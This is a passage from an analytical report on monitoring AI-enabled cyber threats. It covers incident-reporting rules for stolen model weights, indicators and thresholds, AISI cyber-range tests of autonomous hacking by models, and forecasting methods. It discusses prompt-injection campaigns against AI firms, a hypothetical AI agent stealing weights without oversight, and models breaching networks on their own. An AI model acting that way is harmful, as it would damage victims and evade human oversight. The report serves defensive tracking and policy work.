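| EU and UK data protection law | Any organisation that loses control of personal data | 72 hours; data protection regulator | Not automatically, but people at high risk must hear of it |
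| UK's NIS Regulations | Cloud services and operators of essential services | 72 hours; the relevant regulator | Usually not |

CIRCIA's reporting duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA had postponed that rule to May 2026, so anyone tracking incidents should check its current status before relying on it. Most other American breach laws concern personal data, and model weights are not normally personal data.

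The UK rules cover incidents that substantially affect a digital service, so they may not cover a thief who copies a file without disrupting the service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced by the government in November 2025, would require a first notice within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. Britain has no reporting law specific to frontier models.

Fines under NIS2 can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations, and fines in the UK can reach £17 million. A large cloud host that hides a breach therefore risks a far larger fine than a developer does under the state AI laws.

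### Voluntary channels

Developers can warn each other much faster than a regulator can warn them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders don't see what they exchange, and developers outside the forum may not get the warnings.

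Developers also share information with government cyber agencies, such as CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and with the American and British AI institutes, which test models under voluntary agreements. Some of this information eventually becomes public, but that can take a long time. The American agencies' September 2026 advisory on distillation described activity going back to late 2024.

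The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 American law, protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods. Company lawyers will be more reluctant to approve sharing when they don't know whether that protection will still exist in a few months.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might discover an unreported theft, but these commitments don't require anyone to tell the public about it.

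Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Outsiders are unlikely to learn much from it about thefts, especially if one side suspects the other of ordering them.

Public databases depend heavily on the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database group news articles about the same event under one entry, while the OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically. Both are useful for finding missed cases and duplicates. But ten articles about one Anthropic report still have only one source, and a rise in the totals may just mean that journalists have become more interested in AI.

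### A theft of weights, day by day

Suppose a foreign group breaks into a cloud host that stores a leading American developer's newest model. The host has its main European office in Ireland. The developer is listed on an American stock exchange, has signed the EU's Code, and sells its models in Europe and in all three states.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the host discovers the intrusion and tells the developer. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer establishes that the group has copied about 40 percent of the model's weights. On Monday, March 8, it decides that investors need to know. Nobody has been hurt, and the stolen files contain no personal data.

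| Due | Who reports | To whom | Under which rule | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2 | Host | Irish cyber authority | NIS2, first warning | No |
| Thursday, March 4 | Host | Irish cyber authority | NIS2, full notice | No |
| Thursday, March 4 | Host | CISA | CIRCIA, if its rule is in force and covers the host | No |
| Monday, March 8 | Developer | AI Office | Code of Practice, five days | No |
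| Friday, March 12 | Developer | SEC | Securities rules | Yes |
| Sunday, April 4 | Host | Irish cyber authority | NIS2, final report | No |
| Monday, April 5 | Developer | AI Office | Code of Practice, four-week update if the case is still open | No |
| No report due | Developer | California, New York and Illinois | No death or bodily injury | No |

The British regulator would probably not get a report either, unless the break-in disrupted the host's service there.

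The developer could also argue that 40 percent of the weights is not a working model, so the breach isn't serious enough to report under the Code. That argument would be weak, since the group might come back for the rest, but the criteria are unclear enough to allow it.

The public would first hear of the theft on March 12, eleven days after the host found the intrusion. The SEC filing must describe the main features of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper the response. It might mention "proprietary information" without identifying the files as model weights. The Attorney General can also delay the filing for national security or public safety reasons. If the developer were not listed, none of these rules would require it to inform the public.

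Now suppose the group gets the rest of the weights and somebody uses the stolen model to make a poison that injures a person. The developer has good reason to believe this happened on June 7 and confirms it on June 21. It must report to New York and Illinois by June 10. Its California deadline is July 6, by which time the thieves could have been using the full model for months. California's deadline is later because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only if an incident has definitely taken place.

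One clause in the state laws could cover some thefts even if no one is injured. If an AI agent stole the weights without meaningful human oversight and the loss exceeded $1 billion, the theft might count as harm from a catastrophic risk, because these laws include intangible property. Lawyers could dispute whether copying a file is a "loss" when the owner still has the original. The duty to report could also fall on the developer whose model stole the weights, who may not be the victim.

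### A customer who misuses the model

Next, suppose a criminal with a paid account uses the same developer's model to steal customer records from 40 companies, much as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. The developer notices on Monday, March 1, and bans the account.

The state AI laws require no report unless the damage passes $1 billion and the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The Code might require one by Saturday, March 6, because its five-day category also mentions cyberattacks. But a developer could decide that the breaches were not serious enough or that its model's role was too small. The 40 victims must report stolen personal data within 72 hours of noticing the theft if European or British data protection law applies to them, but they probably don't know the criminal used an AI model.

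So the authorities could receive 40 reports that don't mention AI, while the only company that knows AI was involved may have no duty to tell them. Some victims might not know they have been robbed. A simple fix would be to require the developer to notify the victims it can identify and one cyber agency, which could then match the reports.

The state laws also would not require reports of some of the most serious cases from 2026. Alibaba's distillation campaign would not qualify because nobody accessed Claude's weights. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, well below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's 24-hour rule would not require a warning about a similar user either, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

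### How much should the public learn?

If each company decides what to disclose, regulators can't compare companies or notice that several have the same problem. Another reason for a duty to report, given in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost before the company realises what happened. The European Commission therefore expects developers to keep track of this information beforehand.

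However, publishing everything at once would be a mistake. In the invented case, a detailed notice on March 3 would reveal to the thieves what the developer had detected, perhaps while they were still inside its systems. It could also show other groups which host to attack.

Public notices are also a slow way to warn other targets. The criminal GTG-50020 reached a new AI company about every three hours, so if the first victim had taken 72 hours to report, the attacker would have reached about two dozen companies by then. Urgent warnings should go directly to other developers and hosts, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum.

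Fear of lawsuits is also a reasonable objection, since OpenAI already faces several over Tumbler Ridge. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this principle will always hold in practice, and it wouldn't bind an American court. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. Under a related, long-standing arrangement in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system can avoid some penalties.

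These objections apply only weakly to delayed statistics. A regulator could publish, after six months, how many attempts to access model weights it knew of, how many succeeded, and how long intruders kept access. It could name the companies later still, or only when customers need to protect themselves. There are so few frontier developers that readers might still guess who was involved, but by then the information would be of little use to an attacker.

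The yearly summaries that the states plan to publish can't be used to count attempts, because they will cover only critical safety incidents and leave out anything that could compromise a developer's security or trade secrets. If California's first summary lists no thefts of model weights, there could still have been any number of thefts in which nobody was hurt. A tracker should quote the legal definition of a critical safety incident next to any figure from these summaries and should not record the figure as a count of attempts.

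## Choosing indicators and thresholds through 2028

The yearly summaries from American states won't show whether attacks on AI systems are increasing, so a tracker has to watch other things. An indicator is something observable whose change shows that a threat is growing, shrinking or changing in kind. A threshold is a value of an indicator at which the tracker revises the assessment. The tracker should set each threshold in advance, because almost any new figure can look alarming to someone who is already worried.

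### What makes an indicator useful

Somebody has to be able to observe an indicator and be willing to publish it. The number of intelligence officers running open-weight models on their own machines would be very informative, but outsiders can't count them.

An indicator is also more useful if it changes before the harm occurs. Leading indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, do this. Concurrent indicators, such as the volume of a distillation campaign, change along with the attacks. Lagging indicators, such as convictions, can come years later. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Lagging indicators are still worth tracking because they show whether the leading ones predicted anything.

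Finally, a good indicator distinguishes between rival explanations. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, a German account of Google's November 2026 report, says that the numbers of published software flaws and of exploits both almost doubled between January and August. This could mean that attackers are finding more flaws, or that defenders are finding and fixing more. The time between a flaw's disclosure and the first mass attack is more informative. A campaign probably assisted by a language model was attacking hundreds of organisations four days after a flaw in the print-management software PaperCut was disclosed.

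The same article gives underground prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens for access to AI models, so a tracker should follow the price of one product instead of the average, and also count the sellers. If the price rises while sellers disappear, bans are probably working, but if the number of sellers rises too, more people want stolen access.

### The UK institute's network tests

The best public evidence on what models could do for an attacker comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them without human help.

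AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The designers planted a route through the network, which has no defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. Both versions of Mythos Preview have the same name, so a tracker should also record the version and test date.

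On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

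The five-hour figure in many headlines was the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' general ability, since a larger budget or a human assistant could improve the results. It is less clear for this test, because a configuration error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The models might do worse on a corrected version.

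The developers' usual safeguards were also off, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Trackers would therefore learn much more from a range with active defenders than from another undefended one, however hard.

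### How far open-weight models are behind

A developer can ban an attacker from a closed model but not from an open-weight one. Defenders therefore have time to prepare until open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI estimates how long that takes by matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that has similar scores and comparing their release dates.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of two leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

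The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was longer than seven months. The published range therefore describes the best open-weight model on each test, which is the right thing to measure because an attacker can choose the best model available.

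Other estimates are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that an AISI official said in June that the gap was five to seven months. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (in Russian) reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the testing company Vals's network-attack tasks, against 81 percent for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. This suggests a small gap, but converting eight percentage points into months requires knowing how quickly the scores rise.

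A lag in skill may also overstate how much time defenders have. AISI estimates that a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but an attacker with many possible targets doesn't need it to succeed often.

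### Testing the lag on a real prediction

A closed model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. Adding four to seven months puts the predicted first completion by an open-weight model between August and November.

It happened slightly earlier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on July 23, 2026, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot released the weights later, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

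Anyone with enough computing power can therefore now run a model that sometimes breaks into a small, weakly defended network by itself. So if Anthropic or OpenAI sees fewer such attacks, that is no longer good evidence that fewer are happening.

But one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. So an open-weight model completed the range early, but Kimi K3 had not caught up with the best closed models of the time. The record should have separate entries for "first completion" and "comparable performance".

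If no open-weight model had completed the range by the end of November, at least two explanations would have been possible. The lag might have grown, since AISI had warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of April. Or there might have been a capable model that nobody had tested. A tracker would need a list of tested models to distinguish between these explanations.

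The next prediction concerns Zero Energy. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that, according to AISI, comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months gives January to April 2027. Counting from the publication of the test in December would give April to July. The tracker should test the earlier window because AISI's method uses release dates. It should also define success now to avoid arguments later, for example as five solves in ten runs on the original version of the range.

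### Twelve indicators

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Indicator | Kind | Source and rhythm | Latest value | Threshold | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested cyber capability | Leading | AISI, several times a year | Two models solved Zero Energy in all 23 finished runs (December 2026) | A model that starts outside a network with active defenders succeeds in half its runs | Safeguards are off, and real networks differ |
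| Lag of open-weight models | Leading | AISI, irregular | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Under 3 months or over 10 | AISI may not test the best model |
| Price of stolen AI access | Leading | Google, roughly quarterly | Average account price more than doubled during 2026 (September) | One product's price, as a share of the official price, halves or doubles in six months | Sellers advertise prices that buyers may not pay |
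| Prompt-injection success | Leading | Developers' system cards, with major models | 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra in 15 tries, on different tests (2026) | New attacks by outside testers beat the best model over 50% or under 1% of the time | Old attacks make new models look safe |
| Biological uplift for novices | Leading | Laboratory trials, irregular | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without (2026, with mid-2025 models) | AI at least doubles success, and the whole 95% range shows a benefit | Experts may benefit differently |
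| Time from disclosed flaw to mass attack | Concurrent | Google and security companies, case by case | Four days for PaperCut (November 2026 report) | Under 24 hours in three cases in a quarter | Attackers may have known the flaw already |
| Share of operations run mostly by agents | Concurrent | Anthropic, one to three times a year | A majority, but including operations that people directed (September 2026) | Over half are orchestrated by AI | Anthropic selects novel cases |
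| Time from entry to theft | Concurrent | Anthropic and incident-response companies, irregular | "Only hours" in one breach (September 2026) | Median under one hour in at least 20 cases | Fast thefts get more publicity |
| Distillation volume | Concurrent | Anthropic and Google, irregular | About 1.64 million exchanges a day by Alibaba (May to July 2026) | One company exceeds 5 million a day for a month | Developers may simply detect more |
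| Spread of influence operations | Concurrent | OpenAI, about three times a year | One Category Five case (October 2026) | One Category Six case, or three Category Fives in a year, with outside evidence | Operators exaggerate their success |
| Confirmed thefts of frontier weights | Lagging | Companies, courts and Congress, case by case | None publicly confirmed at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (2026) | One | Victims may not know or tell |
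| Statutory incident counts | Lagging | California from 2027, New York from 2028, yearly | First summary due in 2027 | Any injury involving stolen weights | Thefts without injuries don't count |

A single theft is enough to change the assessment of weight security, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. The row covers only frontier models, but thefts of smaller ones are worth noting because they show that intruders already consider models worth stealing. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes a healthcare organisation that lost its own AI model along with drug research, and an AI media company whose internal material was taken for extortion.

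The share of operations run by agents is probably the easiest indicator to misuse. In November 2025, MSSP Alert reported that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work in one Chinese campaign. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that a majority of the cyber operations in its report used AI for "direct execution or orchestration". These figures don't form a trend, because the first is a share of the work in one campaign and the second is a share of operations. Anthropic's figure also combines direct execution and orchestration, which the case record treats as separate degrees of AI use. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that the attacks Google described in November were not autonomous at every stage.

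Distillation volumes have a similar problem. According to Morris, Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts, but without their dates nobody can compare them with Alibaba's daily rate.

With twelve indicators, some will cross their thresholds by accident. If each had a 5 percent chance of doing so in any quarter, independently of the others, at least one would give a false alarm in about 46 percent of quarters. Requiring two readings in a row would reduce this to about 3 percent, if errors in successive quarters are unrelated. This works for prices, but waiting for a second yearly report would take too long, so slow indicators are better checked against another source. A confirmed theft of model weights or an injury needs no second reading.

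### The calendar to December 2028

| Date | Event | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois' frontier AI laws take effect | Whether developers change what they publish voluntarily |
| During 2027 | California's first yearly summary; Britain's G20 presidency, with AI at the top of its agenda | The legal definition behind each count; any agreement on sharing incident data |
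| Early 2027, then every six months | OpenAI's Community Safety Report | Numbers of flagged and referred accounts |
| January to April 2027 | Predicted window for an open-weight model to solve Zero Energy | Which models AISI has tested |
| Mid-February to mid-May 2027 | Google's window for sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks | Attackers' logs covering every stage |
| April 2027 | French presidential election begins | Influence operations, and who spreads them |
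| August 2027 | Kenyan general election | The same |
| January 2028 | Taiwanese presidential election | The same, especially Chinese operations |
| During 2028 | New York's first yearly summary; Illinois' outside audits begin | Any difference from California's count |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | Influence operations, and changes in AI policy afterwards |
| December 2028 | Final review | Every prediction still open |

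The final review should also revisit two publications from late 2026 by Britain's NCSC. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat to 2028, and *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Illinois' first summary is due by January 1, 2029, just too late for this review.

Elections deserve an entry because they change what operators want to achieve. But investigators also look harder for influence operations before an election, so a rise in published cases is weak evidence by itself that operations have increased. Comparing a platform's findings with its own from the previous election helps a little.

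### A quarterly review

Reviews in the last week of March, June, September and December would suit Google's and OpenAI's 2026 publishing patterns. If the companies keep these up, every review will have at least one new report to work with. Google also publishes a forecast for the coming year every November (Greenberg, 2025, *Preparing for Threats to Come*). The December review is a good time to compare the forecast from the previous November with what happened.

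1. Enter each new value with the date of the activity and the date of publication.
2. Check whether the source has changed its definition, its test or its way of choosing cases.
3. Compare the value with the threshold written down last time.
4. If it has crossed, list the innocent explanations and look for evidence that would rule them out.
5. Record the decision, including a decision to change nothing.
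6. Set the next quarter's thresholds before reading any new reports.

The order matters most in the last step, because an analyst who has just read about a dramatic theft will be tempted to lower the threshold so that the theft counts. Analysts can change a threshold, but they should record the reason beside it and apply the change only from the next review. They can replace an indicator that hasn't affected any decision for a year, unless it covers a rare event such as weight theft.

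### When a test saturates or a source goes quiet

A test is saturated when the best models pass almost every time, so their scores can't rise much further. The Zero Energy range was saturated the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and both Astra models always did, so the results show a large jump in capability but not the limits of the newer models.

A saturated test can still be useful for a while. Time and cost keep changing after the success rate reaches 100 percent. The newer Astra took less than half as long as its predecessor and cost less than half as much. The old range also remains the right test for open-weight models that haven't solved it yet, so AISI should keep running The Last Ones and the original Zero Energy on each new open-weight model, even though the best closed models have already solved them.

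When a test is replaced, evaluators should run at least two models on both versions so that a tracker can distinguish a harder test from a weaker model. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If the next model solves only half its runs on the new version, it may still be better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Without results from models that took both versions, starting a new series is safer than connecting the old and new scores on a chart.

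When a source stops publishing, analysts should record "no data", never zero, and keep the last value with its date. A few months without a report don't prove that a source has stopped, since Google once left ten months between reports. If a source publishes on a regular schedule, it is reasonable to treat its last value as out of date after two missed dates in a row and ask the publisher why the reports are missing.

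The reason a company stops reporting can affect the assessment. It may have cut its investigations team, received legal advice to say less, or moved its findings into a confidential report to a regulator. None of these means that attackers have become less active. Four of the twelve indicators depend at least partly on Anthropic, so a tracker should find substitutes before they are needed and record them alongside Anthropic's figures for at least two quarters. Decoy systems could replace some of the evidence on agents, but they can't measure distillation. If Anthropic stopped reporting on distillation, the assessment would have to become less certain until another developer published comparable figures.

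## Estimating what goes unreported, and making forecasts

A tracker contains only the cases that somebody caught and chose to publish. Two short calculations can help estimate the rest, though too roughly to give a reliable total. They guard against mistaking the published count for the real one, or taking a lack of reports as a sign of safety.

### Groups that nobody reported

Comparing two threat reports can give a rough estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

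Suppose one company's report describes 20 groups that misuse AI models, another's describes 25, and 5 groups appear in both (all three numbers are invented). The first company caught 5 of the second company's 25 groups, or one in five. If it also caught one in five of all groups, there must be about 100 of them. This simple version tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and Chapman's formula corrects for that:

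*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 21 × 26 / 6 − 1 = 90

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of groups in the two reports, and *m* is the number in both. Together the reports describe 40 different groups, so about 50 would be missing from both. Because only five groups appear in both, the usual 95 percent range for the total number of groups is wide, from about 40 to 140.

The formula assumes that being caught by one company doesn't change a group's chance of being caught by the other. AI companies don't meet this condition. For example, Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Such tips increase the overlap between reports, which makes the estimate too low. If two of the five shared groups were in the second report only because of tips, then without them that report would have had 23 groups, three of them shared, and the estimate would be 125. Careless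 groups also lower the estimate, because both companies catch them easily while more careful groups escape both.

The estimate is too high if actors avoid one of the companies. Attackers who stay away from Claude because Anthropic monitors it will rarely appear in both reports, however many of them OpenAI catches. The estimate is also too high if analysts fail to recognise that two names refer to the same group. Missing two of the five matches would raise it from 90 to more than 135.

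A group that runs only open-weight models on its own machines can't appear in either report, so the formula doesn't count it. When two companies exchange tips, the result is probably best read as a rough minimum, provided somebody has matched the names carefully. A third list based on victims' records, such as Microsoft's, would help because it doesn't depend on which model the attackers used.

### What to infer from silence

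Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that someone steals a frontier model's weights in a given year, and a 30 percent chance that such a theft becomes public. A year could pass without news of a theft either because a theft stayed hidden, with a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or because there was no theft, with a probability of 0.80. After a year without news, the chance that a theft took place is therefore 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15 percent, which is only five points lower than the original estimate.

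The result depends heavily on the chance of disclosure:

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance of a theft after a silent year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

A law requiring companies to announce thefts would therefore make a lack of reports far stronger evidence that no thefts had occurred, even if the law didn't prevent any. Disclosure also becomes more likely with time, so a lack of reported thefts from last month is weaker evidence than a lack of reported thefts from years ago.

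Small risks of unreported theft also add up over time. If there is a 15 percent chance that a theft occurred in each of three years with no reported thefts, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 39 percent.

Forecasters also have to distinguish a theft from a publicly known theft. In this example, the yearly chance of a publicly known theft is only 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* is a small play-money prediction market on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose such a theft before 2027. In May 2026, traders put the chance at 41 percent. If only 30 percent of thefts became public, that estimate would be too high even if a theft were certain. The traders may have expected companies to disclose thefts much more often, or they may have estimated the chance of a theft instead of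 the chance of an announcement.

### How earlier forecasts have done

On May 7, 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely to 2027". On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent. The Chinese campaign GTG-1002, disclosed six months later, fitted this forecast because people still made the critical decisions. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November 2026 could find and exploit flaws without a person, but those flaws already had fixes, so it may not count as "advanced". The forecast has not failed, but it looks weaker than it did a year ago. "To 2027" could also mean either the beginning or the end of that year.

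The agency was less accurate about who would benefit. It expected AI to help mainly skilled actors, those who could adapt models or build their own, to find unknown flaws, and to help hacktivists with opportunistic work. But GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist with stolen keys, developed an attack on an undocumented WordPress flaw with Claude's help.

The NCSC expected AI to improve old methods, not create new ones, and this has held up. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The NCSC also expected most groups to repurpose existing models. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian hackers have been retraining open-source models instead of building their own. The evidence on both points comes from the NCSC, which also made the forecasts.

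The hardest judgement to score is that AI would "almost certainly" increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. The NCSC had made a similar two-year forecast in January 2024. Kaye reports in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns* that nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204 in the year to September 2025. The total fell to 80 the following year, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, and these totals don't show how many involved AI. Still, if the rise to 204 supported the forecast, the fall to 80 is evidence against it.

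A tracker needs the original wording of forecasts, because reports of the agency's latest one differ on how probable the threat is. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British infrastructure by 2028. The summary in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* uses "likely". On the British scale, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent and "likely" means 55 to 75 percent.

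Some official warnings can't be scored. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies wrote that frontier models would exceed industry expectations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). Less than six months later, two models solved the Zero Energy test, though the UK AI Security Institute had expected that no model released in 2026 would. That supports the warning, but the agencies hadn't named any event that would prove them wrong.

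Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, announced on November 4, 2025, has a similar weakness. Its predictions about AI come without probabilities. Google was right that attackers would use agents to automate more steps of their operations. It also expected AI use to go from "the exception to the norm", but nobody can check that without knowing how many attackers don't use AI.

Google also predicted that prompt injection would progress to large-scale theft and sabotage. GTG-50020's campaign against about thirty AI companies comes closest, but only the first vendor it attacked is known to have lost anything to planted instructions. Google was probably right about the direction, but public evidence doesn't yet show attacks on that scale. Google expected the extortion group ShinyHunters to clone voices for phone scams. Suspected affiliates did use AI heavily in 2026, but in the published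 case they relied on leaked credentials. Anthropic would not have seen their phone calls, so this prediction remains open.

The best-known forecast of a weight theft is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which China steals the weights of the most advanced American model in February 2027. A supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts that the US government would find out within a month, but the public might not. The absence of a reported theft in March 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the scenario. One of its details already looks accurate. The scenario put China's leading developer about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026, and that July the UK institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models on cyber tasks.

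Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend these workshops may be more worried than their colleagues, but they also know more about the defences.

Other experts have been wrong in both directions. Those who forecast the results of the laboratory trial with novices overestimated how much AI would help, while the UK institute underestimated how well AI could hack. Two errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to apply the same correction to every expert forecast.

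Forecasting platforms have a good record on a few easy questions. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether one of Meta's models would leak by 2023. Forecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen. In March 2023, about two months after the question closed, a different Meta model leaked. The forecast was right about the first model, but it would have misled anyone who took it as the general risk of a leak at Meta.

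### Five questions for the end of 2028

A good forecasting question specifies what counts, who decides and when it closes. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, for example, includes a question about weights "stolen or leaked" from "any AI system" of a frontier lab, so a leak of a small, outdated model might count. The questions below cover evidence published from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2028. The starting probabilities, like the thresholds for the indicators, are judgement calls.

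1. Will anyone confirm the theft of a closed frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI? A statement by the company, an official advisory or a court judgment settles it. Insider theft counts, and so does a copy of more than half the weights. Distillation, unauthorised use and an indictment alone don't count. An older theft counts if the first confirmation comes in this period. Starting probability: 15 percent.
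2. Will AI agents choose a victim, break in and steal data without any human decision along the way? The victim must have a staffed security team, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the NCSC or CISA must publish the case using the attackers' own logs. The attacker may name a country or an industry beforehand but may not approve any step. What the NCSC calls "unsanctioned actions" by models under test don't count, because no adversary intended them. Starting probability: 60 percent.
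3. Will a British authority or the affected operator confirm a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure that used AI-powered malware? The malware must use a model while it runs. If officials say "AI-powered" without explaining what they mean, the answer is no. Starting probability: 30 percent, far below the NCSC's own forecast, because this definition is strict and victims may stay silent.
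4. Will one campaign of planted instructions take data, keys or money from at least 20 organisations? A provider's or security company's report settles it if a victim or a second investigator confirms part of it. Altered software packages count only if they changed what an agent did. If sources disagree about the number of victims, the lowest figure applies. Starting probability: 50 percent.
5. Will a randomised laboratory trial find that AI at least doubles novices' success at the core tasks of producing a virus, compared with the internet alone? The published paper settles it, and the whole 95 percent range must show a benefit. Computer-based tests don't count. If trials disagree, the largest one decides. Starting probability: 35 percent.

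Someone who made none of the forecasts should judge the answers and write down the reasons. If the evidence is still unclear on the last day, the answer is no.

### Updating and scoring

Forecasts should change even when no theft is confirmed. If the 15 percent chance of a confirmed weight theft is spread evenly over two years, it should drop to about 8 percent for the remaining year after a year without one. The estimate of hidden thefts should drop much less, for the reasons given above, so the two need separate entries.

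The analyst can update a forecast on news by estimating how much more likely the news would be if the answer were going to be yes than if it were going to be no. A 60 percent probability means odds of 1.5 to 1. If Google reports a near miss, and such a report is twice as likely when the answer is going to be yes, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

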